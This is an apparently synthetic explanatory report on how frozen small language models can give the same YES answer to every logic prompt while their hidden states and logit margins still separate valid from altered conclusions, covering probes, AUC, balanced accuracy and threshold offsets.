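# When a frozen language model gives the same answer whether the prompt is right or wrong

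## How a frozen model produces an answer, and how a probe reads its hidden state

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. Developers and researchers also use these models to check whether a step in an argument holds or a candidate answer is right. A model used this way can fail by giving the same answer to every prompt. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters to judge 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid and half altered so that they no longer followed. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet a classifier they trained on the numbers inside the same model separated valid from altered conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The way a model turns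 a prompt into an answer explains how both results can be true.

### From the prompt to a hidden state

The prompt in that experiment contains numbered premises and a candidate conclusion, followed by the question "Does this conclusion follow from the premises by logical deduction?" and an instruction to answer with one word, YES or NO. In an invented example, the premises are "Every parcel from the north depot carries a barcode" and "Parcel 14 came from the north depot", and the candidate conclusion is "Parcel 14 carries a barcode", which follows. Changing the conclusion to "Parcel 14 does not carry a barcode" gives a second, nearly identical prompt whose conclusion is wrong. Of the study's 600 altered conclusions, 527 reversed a statement's polarity in this way, and the rest swapped names or exchanged parts of the sentence.

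The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is the hidden state there. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examines Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, vectors of 2,048 numbers, and 28 layers.

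Each layer adds to the vectors it receives. An attention step adds information from other positions in the text, and then a small network adds a further contribution computed from each position separately. The hidden state is therefore a running sum of the layers' contributions.

Attention in these models lets a position draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. In the two parcel prompts, the hidden states are therefore identical up to and including the "14" in the candidate conclusion, and can differ only after it. Only the hidden state at the end of the prompt can draw on all of the premises, the conclusion and the question. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) points out that this is also the only position from which the model can produce the next token. Many experiments therefore focus on the hidden state at the last prompt token.

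### From a hidden state to YES

To get from that vector to a word, the model uses another vector for every token in its vocabulary. It multiplies the final hidden state by a token's vector, number by number, and adds up the products to get the token's logit, or raw score. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, write the logit of a token y as z = h·w + b, where h is the hidden state, w is the vector for y and b is a constant for y. In a frozen model w and b are the same for every prompt, so any difference in a token's logit between two prompts must come from h.

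The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The table shows this calculation for the two parcel prompts, using invented logits and a vocabulary of three tokens.

| Token | Right conclusion: logit | Probability | Wrong conclusion: logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 6 | 0.936 | 5 | 0.665 |
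| NO | 2 | 0.017 | 4 | 0.245 |
| The | 3 | 0.047 | 3 | 0.090 |

For the right conclusion the three powers are 403.4, 7.4 and 20.1. They add up to 430.9, and 403.4 divided by 430.9 is 0.936.

Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest probability, which is YES for both prompts. The wrong conclusion in the second prompt does change the scores. It reduces the margin, the YES logit minus the NO logit, from 4 to 1, but greedy decoding still picks YES because the margin is positive. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Over many draws, it would produce NO about a quarter of the time for the second prompt and less than 2% of the time for the first, revealing a difference that greedy decoding hides.

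Experimenters often prefer greedy decoding because it always yields the same text for the same prompt. Kazei uses it throughout. This repeatability is harmless and unrelated to the failure this report examines, in which *different* prompts yield the same answer.

### Forced choice and free-form answers

The third row of the table raises a practical problem because a model may not begin with YES or NO. It might start with "The" and write a sentence instead.

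One way around this is forced choice, in which the experimenter compares only the scores of the permitted answers. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) classify the sentiment of a sentence in the same way, by comparing the probability that the next word is "positive" with the probability that it is "negative". When "The" is excluded, the probability of YES in the invented example becomes 0.982 for the right conclusion and 0.731 for the wrong one.

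The other way is to let the model write free-form text, then search it for an answer. The two methods can give quite different results for the same model. When Villuri and colleagues let an 8-billion-parameter model write freely, 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Its accuracy was 84.8% with those replies counted as errors, compared with 94.3% under forced choice. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, broke the Yes/No format as much as 96% of the time when unconstrained, so the study restricted its output to those two words. This restriction cannot by itself bias the model toward Yes, since both answers remain available.

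Some permitted answers are several tokens long, so Yan and colleagues score each answer by summing the log probabilities of its tokens. On one of their problems, where the right answer was "true", a 9-billion-parameter model's totals were −6.18 for "false", −5.89 for "true" and −3.49 for "unknown". The forced choice is the answer with the highest total, which here was "unknown".

### Frozen models, instruct models and two kinds of correctness

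A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, including the token vectors just described. A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed for the whole study. A new prompt changes the hidden states but not the weights, even when the prompt includes worked examples for the model to imitate. So if a frozen model's answers improve, the cause is the prompt or the way the experimenter turns scores into answers.

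An instruct model is first trained to predict text, then trained further on instructions paired with suitable responses. The second round makes it much better at following a request such as "answer YES or NO". Most of this research uses small instruct models, with roughly 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Small models are suitable because reading hidden states requires a copy of the model, and a small one can run on modest hardware. Kazei used a personal computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

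Prompt correctness means that the claim inside the prompt is right. In the parcel example, that claim is the candidate conclusion, so prompt correctness is fixed before the model runs. It is separate from whether the model's own answer is right. If the conclusion is wrong and the model answers NO, the prompt is incorrect but the answer is correct.

Much of the research on hidden states concerns the second property, whether the model's answer will be right. Kazei, for instance, asks factual questions and tests whether the hidden state predicts that the coming answer will be right. *LUMOS* (2026) stays closer to prompt correctness. It attaches a correct or an incorrect answer to a question and tests whether the hidden state distinguishes them. Prompt correctness and answer correctness are easy to confuse when a model always answers YES, because the model is then right on exactly those prompts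 whose conclusion is right. A classifier trained to predict the model's successes would therefore learn prompt correctness. If the model always answers NO, the two labels are exact opposites.

### The probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's hidden state. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, course material from a research group that studies the internals of neural networks, describes the usual method, which is to run the model on labelled examples, save the hidden states, train the classifier on them without changing the model's weights, and test it on held-out data.

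For the parcel prompts, the input would be the 2,048 numbers at the last prompt token in one chosen layer, and the label would be 1 if the conclusion is right and 0 if it is wrong. The classifier is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The model computes a logit in almost the same way, but its weights come from token vectors learned in training on text, whereas the researcher fits the probe's weights to the labels under study.

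Because of that advantage, probes are tested on held-out cases. A probe with 2,049 adjustable numbers can usually fit any labels on 1,200 prompts, even random ones, so a perfect score on its training examples is no evidence that it found a real pattern. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trains its probes on 70% of 800 examples and tests them on the remaining 30%. Kazei first compresses each state to 16 numbers, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise the examples, and then holds out each of five portions of the data in turn for testing.

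A random split can still overstate how well a probe detects validity. Villuri and colleagues built their 600 arguments from 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. If one structure appeared in both training and test data, a probe might learn that valid conclusions in that structure always contain a "not", and score well without detecting whether the conclusion follows from the premises. They therefore trained on 29 structures, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this until each structure had been tested once.

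The choice of layer needs the same care, because the best test score among probes fitted at 28 layers is partly luck. *LUMOS* chooses the layer on a separate development set. Villuri and colleagues chose it using only the training structures, and got layer 18 of the 0.6-billion-parameter model all 30 times.

### AUC and balanced test sets

The probe's 0.96 is an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct case scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose three prompts with correct conclusions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two with incorrect conclusions score 0.6 and 0.2. Matching each correct prompt with each incorrect one makes six pairs. The correct prompt scores higher in five of them (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half a win, as it does in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at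 known mechanical limits* (2026). A score that is the same for every prompt ties every pair, so its AUC is exactly 0.5.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while accuracy also depends on a cutoff, the score above which a prompt counts as "right". With a cutoff of 0.3, four of the five prompts get the correct label. Lowering the cutoff to 0.1 labels all five "right", so accuracy drops to three in five while the AUC stays at 0.83. Scores can therefore rank prompts well even when the cutoff gives every prompt the same label.

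A method that calls every prompt right scored 60% here because three of the five prompts were right. On a test set with 90 right prompts in 100, it would score 90%. With equal numbers of right and wrong prompts, any method that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Villuri and colleagues used 600 of each. *LUMOS* uses one correct and one incorrect answer for every question, and takes the incorrect one from the model's own mistakes where possible.

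When there are more cases of one kind than the other, researchers can average the accuracies for the two kinds, which gives balanced accuracy. Ding and Zhang asked Qwen2.5-1.5B 80 questions about cause and effect, and the correct answer was Yes for 47.5% of them. The model answered Yes to all 80. Its accuracy was 0.475, which looks slightly worse than guessing, and its balanced accuracy was 0.500.

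### Two readings of one forward pass

Ding and Zhang took a second measurement on those 80 questions, which concerned stories that contradict common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Each forward pass (one run of a prompt through the layers) produced both the model's Yes/No probabilities and the hidden states for a probe, all at the last prompt token. On the model that answered Yes every time, the probe recovered the answer that the story supported with an accuracy above 0.99. This figure should be discounted somewhat because, as Ding and Zhang acknowledge, their label is partly entangled with the format of the question.

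Villuri and colleagues made the same comparison on the logic prompts, but for the 0.6-billion-parameter model they took the hidden state one step later, at the answer token. The model answered YES on every trial, so the probe could not infer the label from the word itself. With a standard cutoff of 0.5, the probe was right on 89.8% of the 1,200 trials, while the model's answers were right on 50.0%.

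## What it means for answers to collapse to one pattern

When a model answers YES to 1,200 prompts in a row, the answers alone do not show how much its internal state differs between right and wrong prompts. The scores behind the answers may still vary from prompt to prompt, or they may be as uniform as the answers. A model that switches between YES and NO can be just as useless as a judge if its answers are unrelated to whether the prompts are right.

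### Three levels of collapse

A model gives a constant answer when it outputs the same answer to every prompt, even if the probabilities behind that answer vary. The two parcel prompts get the same answer, but someone who can see their margins of 4 and 1 could still tell them apart.

When the output distribution is constant, the probabilities are the same for both prompts, not just the answers. Suppose the margin were 3 for both parcel prompts. Under forced choice, each would give YES a probability of 0.953, and sampling would produce NO about 5% of the time. Neither reading the scores nor drawing thousands of samples would help tell the two prompts apart. A real model can come close to this but will rarely match it exactly, because changing a word in the prompt almost always moves the logits a little.

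A model's answers can also vary without depending on whether the prompt is right. They might depend instead on the names in the prompt, the phrasing of the question or the order of the examples. Llama 3.1 8B's answers had little relation to correctness in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, whose questions ask, for instance, whether something that will probably happen might happen. The model barely favored Yes or No overall, but its accuracy was between 43.5% and 54.4% in all four groups of questions (valid and invalid inferences, each with a positive and a negated question). About 14% of its replies were neither Yes nor No and counted as errors, but even among the rest it was right only about 54% of the time.

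Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If V is whether the prompt is right and A is the model's answer, then I(V; A) = H(A) − H(A|V), where H(A) is the entropy of the answer (how unpredictable it is) and H(A|V) is the entropy that remains once V is known.

If the answer A is constant, its entropy H(A) is zero, so its mutual information with the prompt's correctness V is also zero. If the model instead samples from the same output distribution for every prompt, its answers can vary, but H(A|V) equals H(A), so the mutual information H(A) − H(A|V) is still zero. Seeing the full distribution rather than a sample would not help, because it never changes. Outputs that vary with the prompt but independently of its correctness also have zero mutual information with correctness, although they carry information about something else in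 the prompt.

These cases differ in how much information remains upstream of the answer. Villuri and colleagues point out that under forced choice the final hidden state determines the margin, which determines the answer. Each step can keep or discard information about validity but cannot add any. The margin can therefore carry information about validity even when the answer is constant, and a different decision rule could recover it. If the margin never changes either, no decision rule applied to it can recover anything.

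Both situations seem to occur in practice. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) gave five models of 8 or 9 billion parameters a few labelled sentences followed by a new sentence to label. They measured the margin between the two label words. With eight examples in the prompt, the margins collapsed onto one label in 45 of 86 combinations of model and label words. Subtracting the average margin balanced the labels in all 45 cases but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the labels varied but still carried no information about the sentence.

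### Names in the literature

Researchers call it label bias or response bias when a model favours one option, acquiescence when it favours agreement, and score collapse when its ratings cluster around one value. Guo and Yuan use "label collapse" for a model that outputs the same label whatever the input. "Single output distribution" is not an established term for any of these patterns.

*MultiSoc-4D* (2026) applies the phrase "instruction-induced label collapse" to models that annotate Bengali social media posts. The models answered "No" for 95.4% of posts when asked whether a post was hateful, and for 96.4% when asked whether it was sarcastic. Those rates alone do not establish a collapse, because a good annotator would also answer "No" most of the time if hateful and sarcastic posts were rare.

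This pattern is also called a "response set", a term from questionnaire research for answering out of habit rather than according to a question's content. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) uses it for models whose decisions to keep or give up an answer are unrelated to whether the answer was right. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation between decision and correctness was −0.001.

### Measuring discrimination rather than accuracy

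Suppose a model judges 1,000 prompts and answers YES to all of them. Its accuracy is the share of prompts that are right, which is 50% if 500 are right and 90% if 900 are.

Recall is the share of right prompts, or of wrong ones, that the judge labels correctly. The all-YES model has a recall of 100% on right prompts and 0% on wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two recalls, is 50% whatever the mix of prompts. The table compares this model with three other invented judges. The figures for the two random judges are long-run averages.

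| Judge | Right prompts in 1,000 | Accuracy | Recall on right prompts | Recall on wrong prompts | Balanced accuracy | Lower of the two recalls | Answer entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always YES | 500 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Always YES | 900 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Random, YES 90% of the time | 900 | 82% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.47 | 0 |
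| Fair coin | 900 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Informative, with a lean toward YES | 900 | 91.5% | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 60% | 0.48 | 0.13 |

Answer entropy measures how much the answers vary, but not whether they vary with correctness. The random judge that favours YES has almost the same entropy as the informative judge, though only the informative judge is useful. Accuracy is little better here, since the informative judge scores only 1.5 points higher than the all-YES model.

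*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy for choosing a model to grade other models' outputs. The paper derives it from Youden's J, a statistic from diagnostic testing equal to the sum of the two recalls minus 1. For a YES/NO judge, J is the probability of YES on a right prompt minus the probability of YES on a wrong one. J is zero exactly when YES is equally likely on both, meaning the answer carries no information about correctness. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it is 50% in the same case.

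A value well below 50% is different because reversing the answers of a reliably wrong judge makes them useful. *Before You Interpret the Profile* groups DeepSeek-R1 with three models whose decisions to keep an answer had almost no correlation with being right. But DeepSeek-R1's correlation was −0.80, so its decisions did carry a signal, though an inverted one.

J also determines how much of the difference between two systems a judge can detect. If one system is right 30% of the time and another 80%, Collot and colleagues show that the judge will measure a gap of J times the true 50 points. An all-YES judge has J = 0 and gives both systems a score of 100%.

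In one example, two judges check 1,000 responses for safety violations, and 8.3% of the responses are violations. The judge with the higher accuracy (90% against 85%) has the lower balanced accuracy (75% against 81%). A judge that never reported a violation would have an accuracy of 91.7% on this set, higher than either of the two.

A model that always gives the same answer and one that flips a coin both score 50% on balanced accuracy. The lower of the two recalls distinguishes them, because it is 0 for the constant answerer, 0.5 for the coin-flipper and close to 1 for a competent reasoner. The probability-operator benchmark calls this number the competence floor.

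The floor can rank an uninformative model above an informative one. Granite 3.2 8B leaned heavily toward No and got a floor of 0.287, well below Llama 3.1 8B's 0.469. Averaging each model's accuracy on Yes-correct and No-correct questions reverses the order, with 58.7% for Granite and 48.2% for Llama. The floor and the average measure different things, so a report on a judge needs both.

Guo and Yuan instead combine accuracy with the share of answers that go to one label. On balanced test sets, they define "hard collapse" as a share of at least 95% or at most 5%, with accuracy no higher than 55%, in every condition they tested for that model and pair of labels. "Collapse" means a share of at least 80% or at most 20%, with accuracy no higher than 60%. "Drift" means a share at least 15 points from an even split, with accuracy of at least 70%. A "healthy" model stays within 15 points of an even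 split and has an accuracy of at least 85%. These grades are suited to detecting a favoured label, but none of them covers a model that splits its answers evenly and is right half the time.

Answer frequencies also limit accuracy. On a balanced test set, a model that answers YES with frequency p can have an accuracy of at most 0.5 + min(p, 1 − p). If it answers YES 80% of the time, its accuracy is at most 70%, even if every NO is correct.

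### Failures that look similar

Random guessing also produces 50% accuracy on a balanced set, but a model that guesses by sampling will change its answer across runs of the same prompt, while a model stuck on YES will not. In terms of the three levels, sampling from a constant output distribution with equal probabilities is random guessing. Under greedy decoding, the same prompt always gets the same answer, so an even split unrelated to correctness must come from other differences between the prompts.

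A mild answer bias is much less serious than collapse. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) measures bias as the total variation distance between the model's answers and the true labels, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each option's share of the answers and its share of the labels. With two equally common labels, this is the distance of the Yes share from 50%. On a set of questions about the properties of things, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a distance of 0.036, so it gave one answer about 54% of the time. It was right on 86.3% of the questions.

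A model's answers can carry a lot of information even when it strongly favors one of them. On reading-comprehension questions, the base version of the same model (the version without instruction training) had a distance of 0.410, so it gave one of the two answers about 91% of the time. Its accuracy of 59.0%, though close to chance, is the highest that this split allows by Guo and Yuan's formula, so the model must have been right almost every time it gave its rarer answer.

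Low variety across repeated samples of one prompt, which researchers often call mode collapse, is a separate phenomenon. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 factual questions. All ten answers fell into a single group on 40% of the questions when grouped by shared word pairs, and on 79% with a different grouping method. Training appears to matter, since the rate was 28.5% for the instruct version of Qwen3-14B and 1.0% for its base version.

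Repeated answers can still be informative about the question. An ideal judge would give the same answer all ten times on each prompt, YES to the right prompts and NO to the wrong ones. But methods that estimate a model's uncertainty from disagreement among its samples fail when the samples all agree. On the questions where all ten answers agreed, the uncertainty scores were identical, so the AUC for detecting errors was exactly 0.5. The entropy of the model's token probabilities still had an AUC of 0.603 on those questions.

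*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) extends the idea of mode collapse to open-ended requests, and describes both repetition within one model and similarity between different models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes the strength of that evidence, arguing that the baseline was undemanding and that the thresholds could not distinguish a real loss of ideas from the ordinary influence of a shared prompt and style. Both papers are about variety in writing, so their findings do not bear on whether a judge can tell right from wrong.

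Collapse can also be confused with malformed answers. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, found that adding labelled examples to the prompt can sharply reduce the accuracy of models that take both images and text. Qwen2-VL-2B sorted images into four categories with 94% accuracy with no examples. With 64 correctly labelled examples, its accuracy was 38%, even though every reply was still a valid label.

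LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B's accuracy fell from 72% to 4% with only eight examples. By the time accuracy collapsed, 90–98% of replies from this model and SmolVLM-500M were not valid labels. A model that always gave the same valid label would score 25% on four equally common categories, so a score of 4% rules out that pattern.

Qwen2-VL-2B's well-formed errors also vary with the prompt. Rostami links this kind of collapse to copying the label of the most recent example, so the output depends largely on that label rather than on the query.

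An experimenter's software can misread a valid answer as malformed. Guo and Yuan found that some models write "toxic" as two tokens, "to" and "xic". A program that checks only the first token would count a correct answer of "toxic" as unreadable, so Guo and Yuan search the full text of the reply.

### How common strong answer preferences are

Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 open-weight models from three families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, before applying their correction. The models leaned moderately toward "No" on about 6,600 yes-no questions but spread their answers fairly evenly on four-option exam questions. Larger models and instruction-trained models were usually less biased than smaller or base ones.

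The strongest preferences appeared on 12,000 questions about whether one sentence entails another, with the options 0 (entailment), 1 (neutral) and 2 (contradiction). Most models favoured option 1, and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B never chose option 2. Never choosing one of the three options limits accuracy to two thirds on a balanced set, and the model reached 49.0% on one of the two datasets. Its answers still varied. Its bias on that dataset was 0.333, which is possible only if options 0 and 1 each received at least a third of the answers.

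*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* tested 29 models on 14,320 prompts built from 13 patterns of inference. Only nine had a competence floor above 0.5, and eleven were below 0.30. The best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675. Qwen3-0.6B, which answered YES to every logic prompt in Villuri and colleagues' experiment, gave nearly the same answer every time here too. On questions without negation, it was right on 99.7% of valid inferences and 3.0% of invalid ones.

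For nine of the 29 models, accuracy differed by more than 50 points between questions whose correct answer was Yes and those whose correct answer was No. Five of these models leaned toward Yes and four toward No. The direction varied even within the Qwen3 family, whose models leaned toward Yes at 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters but toward No at 4, 14 and 32 billion.

The wording of a question can also change how often a model answers Yes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered Yes 23.5% of the time when the benchmark asked whether a conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid", and 84.5% of the time when the same questions used "not correct" or "not valid". A question such as "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement, so part of this change may reflect a different reading of the question rather than a preference for a word.

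*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tests whether models share the human tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Braun gave five models nine tasks on legal documents in English, German and Polish, and phrased each question in five ways. A neutral version offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void". Other versions asked whether the first option was true, or whether the model agreed or disagreed with it.

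In English, switching from the neutral version to the plain yes-no version raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B chose the second option 479 times out of 3,394 in the neutral version and answered "no" 1,391 times in the yes-no version. Braun concludes that the models lean toward the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

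The evidence that the model leans toward the word "no" itself is weaker than the evidence that its answers shift. It rests on the question "Do you disagree...?", where "no" means choosing the first option. Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" to this version 1,390 times, which Braun compares with the 479 times it chose the second option in the neutral version. But the model chose the first option 2,915 times in the neutral version, so a consistent model would have answered "no" 2,915 times.

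By that comparison, all five models said "no" too rarely in English. Every model chose the second option more often in the plain, "agree" and "disagree" versions than in the neutral one. This could be a tendency to reject the proposed option, or the neutral version may have drawn extra answers to the first option by listing it first.

To separate these explanations, an experiment has to vary the word, its position and the verdict independently. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) did this with 20 moral dilemmas, ten frontier models in 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials. A consistent model should give opposite answers to "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", so a model that says "no" to both is biased toward the word or its position. Printing "no" before "yes" in half the trials separates those two biases. Replacing the words with the letters A and B then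 shows whether the model is biased toward an affirmative verdict, whatever symbol stands for it.

On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.70 toward the word "no" and −0.21 toward the option printed last. Its bias toward either verdict was indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no bias toward a word (−0.03) but a bias of +0.42 toward the affirmative verdict. A simple comparison of its "approve" and "oppose" answers would have shown a bias of only −0.08.

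The pulls were partial biases, largest on dilemmas where the model was close to undecided and absent where it strongly favored one answer. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so the experiment measures response bias and can't show whether the model abandoned a correct answer.

Most of the preferences in these surveys are also partial, in that the models still give the less favoured answer on some prompts. Total or near-total collapse also occurs, but it can depend on a detail as incidental as the choice of label words. With eight examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B collapsed on 13 of the 18 pairs of label words that Guo and Yuan could score, and Qwen3.5 9B on 7 of 20. When they kept the same sentiment examples and changed only the labels, Llama 3 chose "quiet" over "loud" for practically every sentence, but "strong" over "weak" for only 59%. With "circle" and "square" as the labels, all five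 models answered "circle" practically every time.

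## How a shifted decision threshold makes every answer YES

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 logical conclusions, but its margin of YES over NO was usually larger for a valid conclusion than for an altered one. The difference did not change the answer because YES outscored NO on every prompt. Villuri and colleagues concluded that a single number, the distance between the model's average margin and the point at which its answer would change, accounts for most of the failure.

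### The experiment

The arguments come from a collection that Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) built for *The Geometry of Reasoning*, a study of how hidden states change as a model reads a proof. They used GPT-5 to write the 30 logical structures, which have 8 to 16 steps each. They also used it to reword the structures for the 20 topics, such as weather, education and sports, in four languages.

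Villuri and colleagues used each of the 600 English versions twice, once with its true conclusion and once with a conclusion altered by a single edit. In 27 cases the edit swaps parts between the two halves of a sentence, so a claim about an application and a module becomes a claim about the module and the application.

A language model wrote all 600 altered conclusions and might have left traces of its style in them. Villuri and colleagues therefore added 503 wrong conclusions made by fixed rules that negate the main clause, turn "some" into "all", or swap roles or names. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all of these too, and to every prompt in a separate task about positions in a maze.

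The probe's AUC was 0.964 (95% confidence interval 0.950 to 0.976), and at least 0.90 on each of the 30 structures. Probes on the earliest layers did little better than chance, with AUCs of at most 0.60 through layer 4. The AUC reached about 0.95 by layer 16, so information about validity develops in the middle of the network. On 73 wrong conclusions that rearrange the words of the true one, the AUC was 0.897, which the probe could not have achieved by detecting an added "not".

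The margin requires no training, only the YES and NO logits from the same run. Its AUC was 0.887, more than four fifths of the way from chance to the probe's score. So most of what the probe recovered from inside the model was already in the model's output scores. The probe's lead of 0.076 is small but reliable, staying positive in all 2,000 bootstrap resamples of the 30 structures.

### Why a good ranking can produce a constant answer

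Both logits come from the same final hidden state h, each through its token's vector w, so the margin reduces to a single product:

m = h·w(YES) − h·w(NO) = h·u, where u = w(YES) − w(NO)

The vector u is the same for every prompt, so the margin m measures how far the hidden state extends along one fixed direction. When the model must choose between YES and NO, the probability of YES is 1/(1 + e^−m), so the answer is YES whenever m is above zero.

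Now write h̄ for the average hidden state over all the prompts. The margin splits into two parts:

m = h̄·u + (h − h̄)·u

The first part, the average margin, is the same for every prompt, so only the second part can distinguish a right prompt from a wrong one. If the average margin is large and positive and the second part varies only a little, the sum never drops below zero, however well the second part tracks whether the prompt is right.

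Suppose three right prompts have margins of 3.9, 3.4 and 2.8, and three wrong ones have margins of 3.0, 2.4 and 2.1. The right prompt has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. But all six margins are positive, so all six answers are YES and only three are correct. Subtracting 2.9 from every margin leaves the order and the AUC unchanged but makes three margins negative, so three answers become NO and four of the six are correct.

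These six invented margins average 2.93, with a standard deviation of 0.60, so the average is 4.9 standard deviations above zero. This distance is the threshold offset. For Qwen3-0.6B it was 4.6. If the margins followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), about two in a million would fall below zero at an offset of 4.6, so the expected number of NO answers in 1,200 prompts would be 0.003.

A closer approximation uses one bell curve for the margins of right prompts and another for those of wrong prompts. The distance between the two averages, divided by the spread within each group, is the class separation, which psychologists call d′. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) converts an AUC to a class separation with the formula d′ = √2 · z(AUC), where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. An AUC of 0.887 gives 1.71, close to the 1.72 that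 Villuri and colleagues measured directly, so bell curves describe these margins well.

The table shows the forced-choice accuracy that the same approximation predicts at several offsets for two models, one that ranks conclusions as well as Qwen3-0.6B and one as well as Qwen3-4B.

| Threshold offset (standard deviations) | Predicted accuracy, margin AUC 0.887 | Predicted accuracy, margin AUC 0.979 |
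|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 85% |
| 1 | 65% | 69% |
| 2 | 52% | 51% |
| 4.6 | 50% | 50% |

At an offset of 2, the better model loses its whole advantage. The top row also agrees with measurements. Qwen3-0.6B was 81.0% accurate after Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold, and Qwen3-4B, whose margins were already nearly centred, was 92.3% accurate.

The fitted threshold for Qwen3-0.6B was a margin of 2.93. If the average margin is close to that, the model would give NO a probability of roughly 3% on a typical right prompt and 7% on a typical wrong one. The model gave the same answer to every prompt under greedy decoding, even though its output distribution changed with the prompt.

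### Changing the question

The model still answered YES every time when the instruction listed YES and NO in reverse order, which suggests that it wasn't simply favouring whichever option came first.

Negating the question had a larger effect. It reverses every correct answer, so a model that still answered YES each time would score 50%. Qwen3-0.6B scored 38% because it now gave 40 NO answers (out of about 200 prompts, judging by these figures), and 32 of them were on altered conclusions, where YES had become correct. A model biased toward the verdict "valid" would have switched mostly to NO. Qwen3-0.6B still answered YES about 80% of the time, which suggests a bias toward the word YES or toward agreeing. But most of its NO answers would have been correct for the original question, so it may also have partly overlooked the negation.

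Villuri and colleagues ran a broader test on five models: Qwen3 at 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Phi-3.5-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. They combined three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two option orders, for a total of 24 prompts per model and 120 configurations. The labels were meaningful words in 90 configurations and arbitrary letters in the other 30, where the model also had to match each letter to a verdict.

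Across the 90 configurations, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew in either direction. Their Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.93. Beyond an offset of about 2, accuracy was at chance for every model, as expected from the bell curves. Some rewordings switched the same model from always answering YES to always answering NO.

Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic. The answer is the sign of the margin, so if the ranking stays fixed, moving the margins away from zero has to lower accuracy. A new phrasing could also have lowered accuracy by making the model worse at separating valid from altered conclusions. But each model's margin AUC varied two to eight times less than its accuracy. Phi-3.5-mini's AUC, for example, stayed between 0.954 and 0.968 across its 18 configurations. For these models and prompts, most of the sensitivity to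 wording therefore came from the offset.

### Direction and threshold

The model's answer could also fail because u points in the wrong direction. The hidden state might clearly separate right prompts from wrong ones along some other direction while the margin hardly differs between them, in which case a new threshold would not help.

Villuri and colleagues checked this by comparing the class separation along u with the separation along the direction a probe learned from the other structures. For Qwen3-0.6B the figures were 1.72 and 2.28, so the model's own readout achieved 75% of the probe's separation. For Qwen3-4B both were 3.74. Reading along u loses some information in the smaller model, but that loss alone would leave accuracy at around 80%. The offset accounts for the remaining drop to 50%.

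However, u is only weakly aligned with the line joining the average right and average wrong hidden states. The cosine between them was 0.19 at 0.6 billion parameters and 0.26 at 4 billion, where 1 would mean that they coincide. Right and wrong prompts can still separate well along u, because separation also depends on how much the hidden states vary along u for unrelated reasons. If they vary little, even a small shift between right and wrong prompts stands out.

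### Larger models

The offset had disappeared in the 4-billion-parameter model, and accuracy rose with it.

| Model | Share of margins above zero | Forced-choice accuracy | Margin AUC | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.5% | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.1% | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

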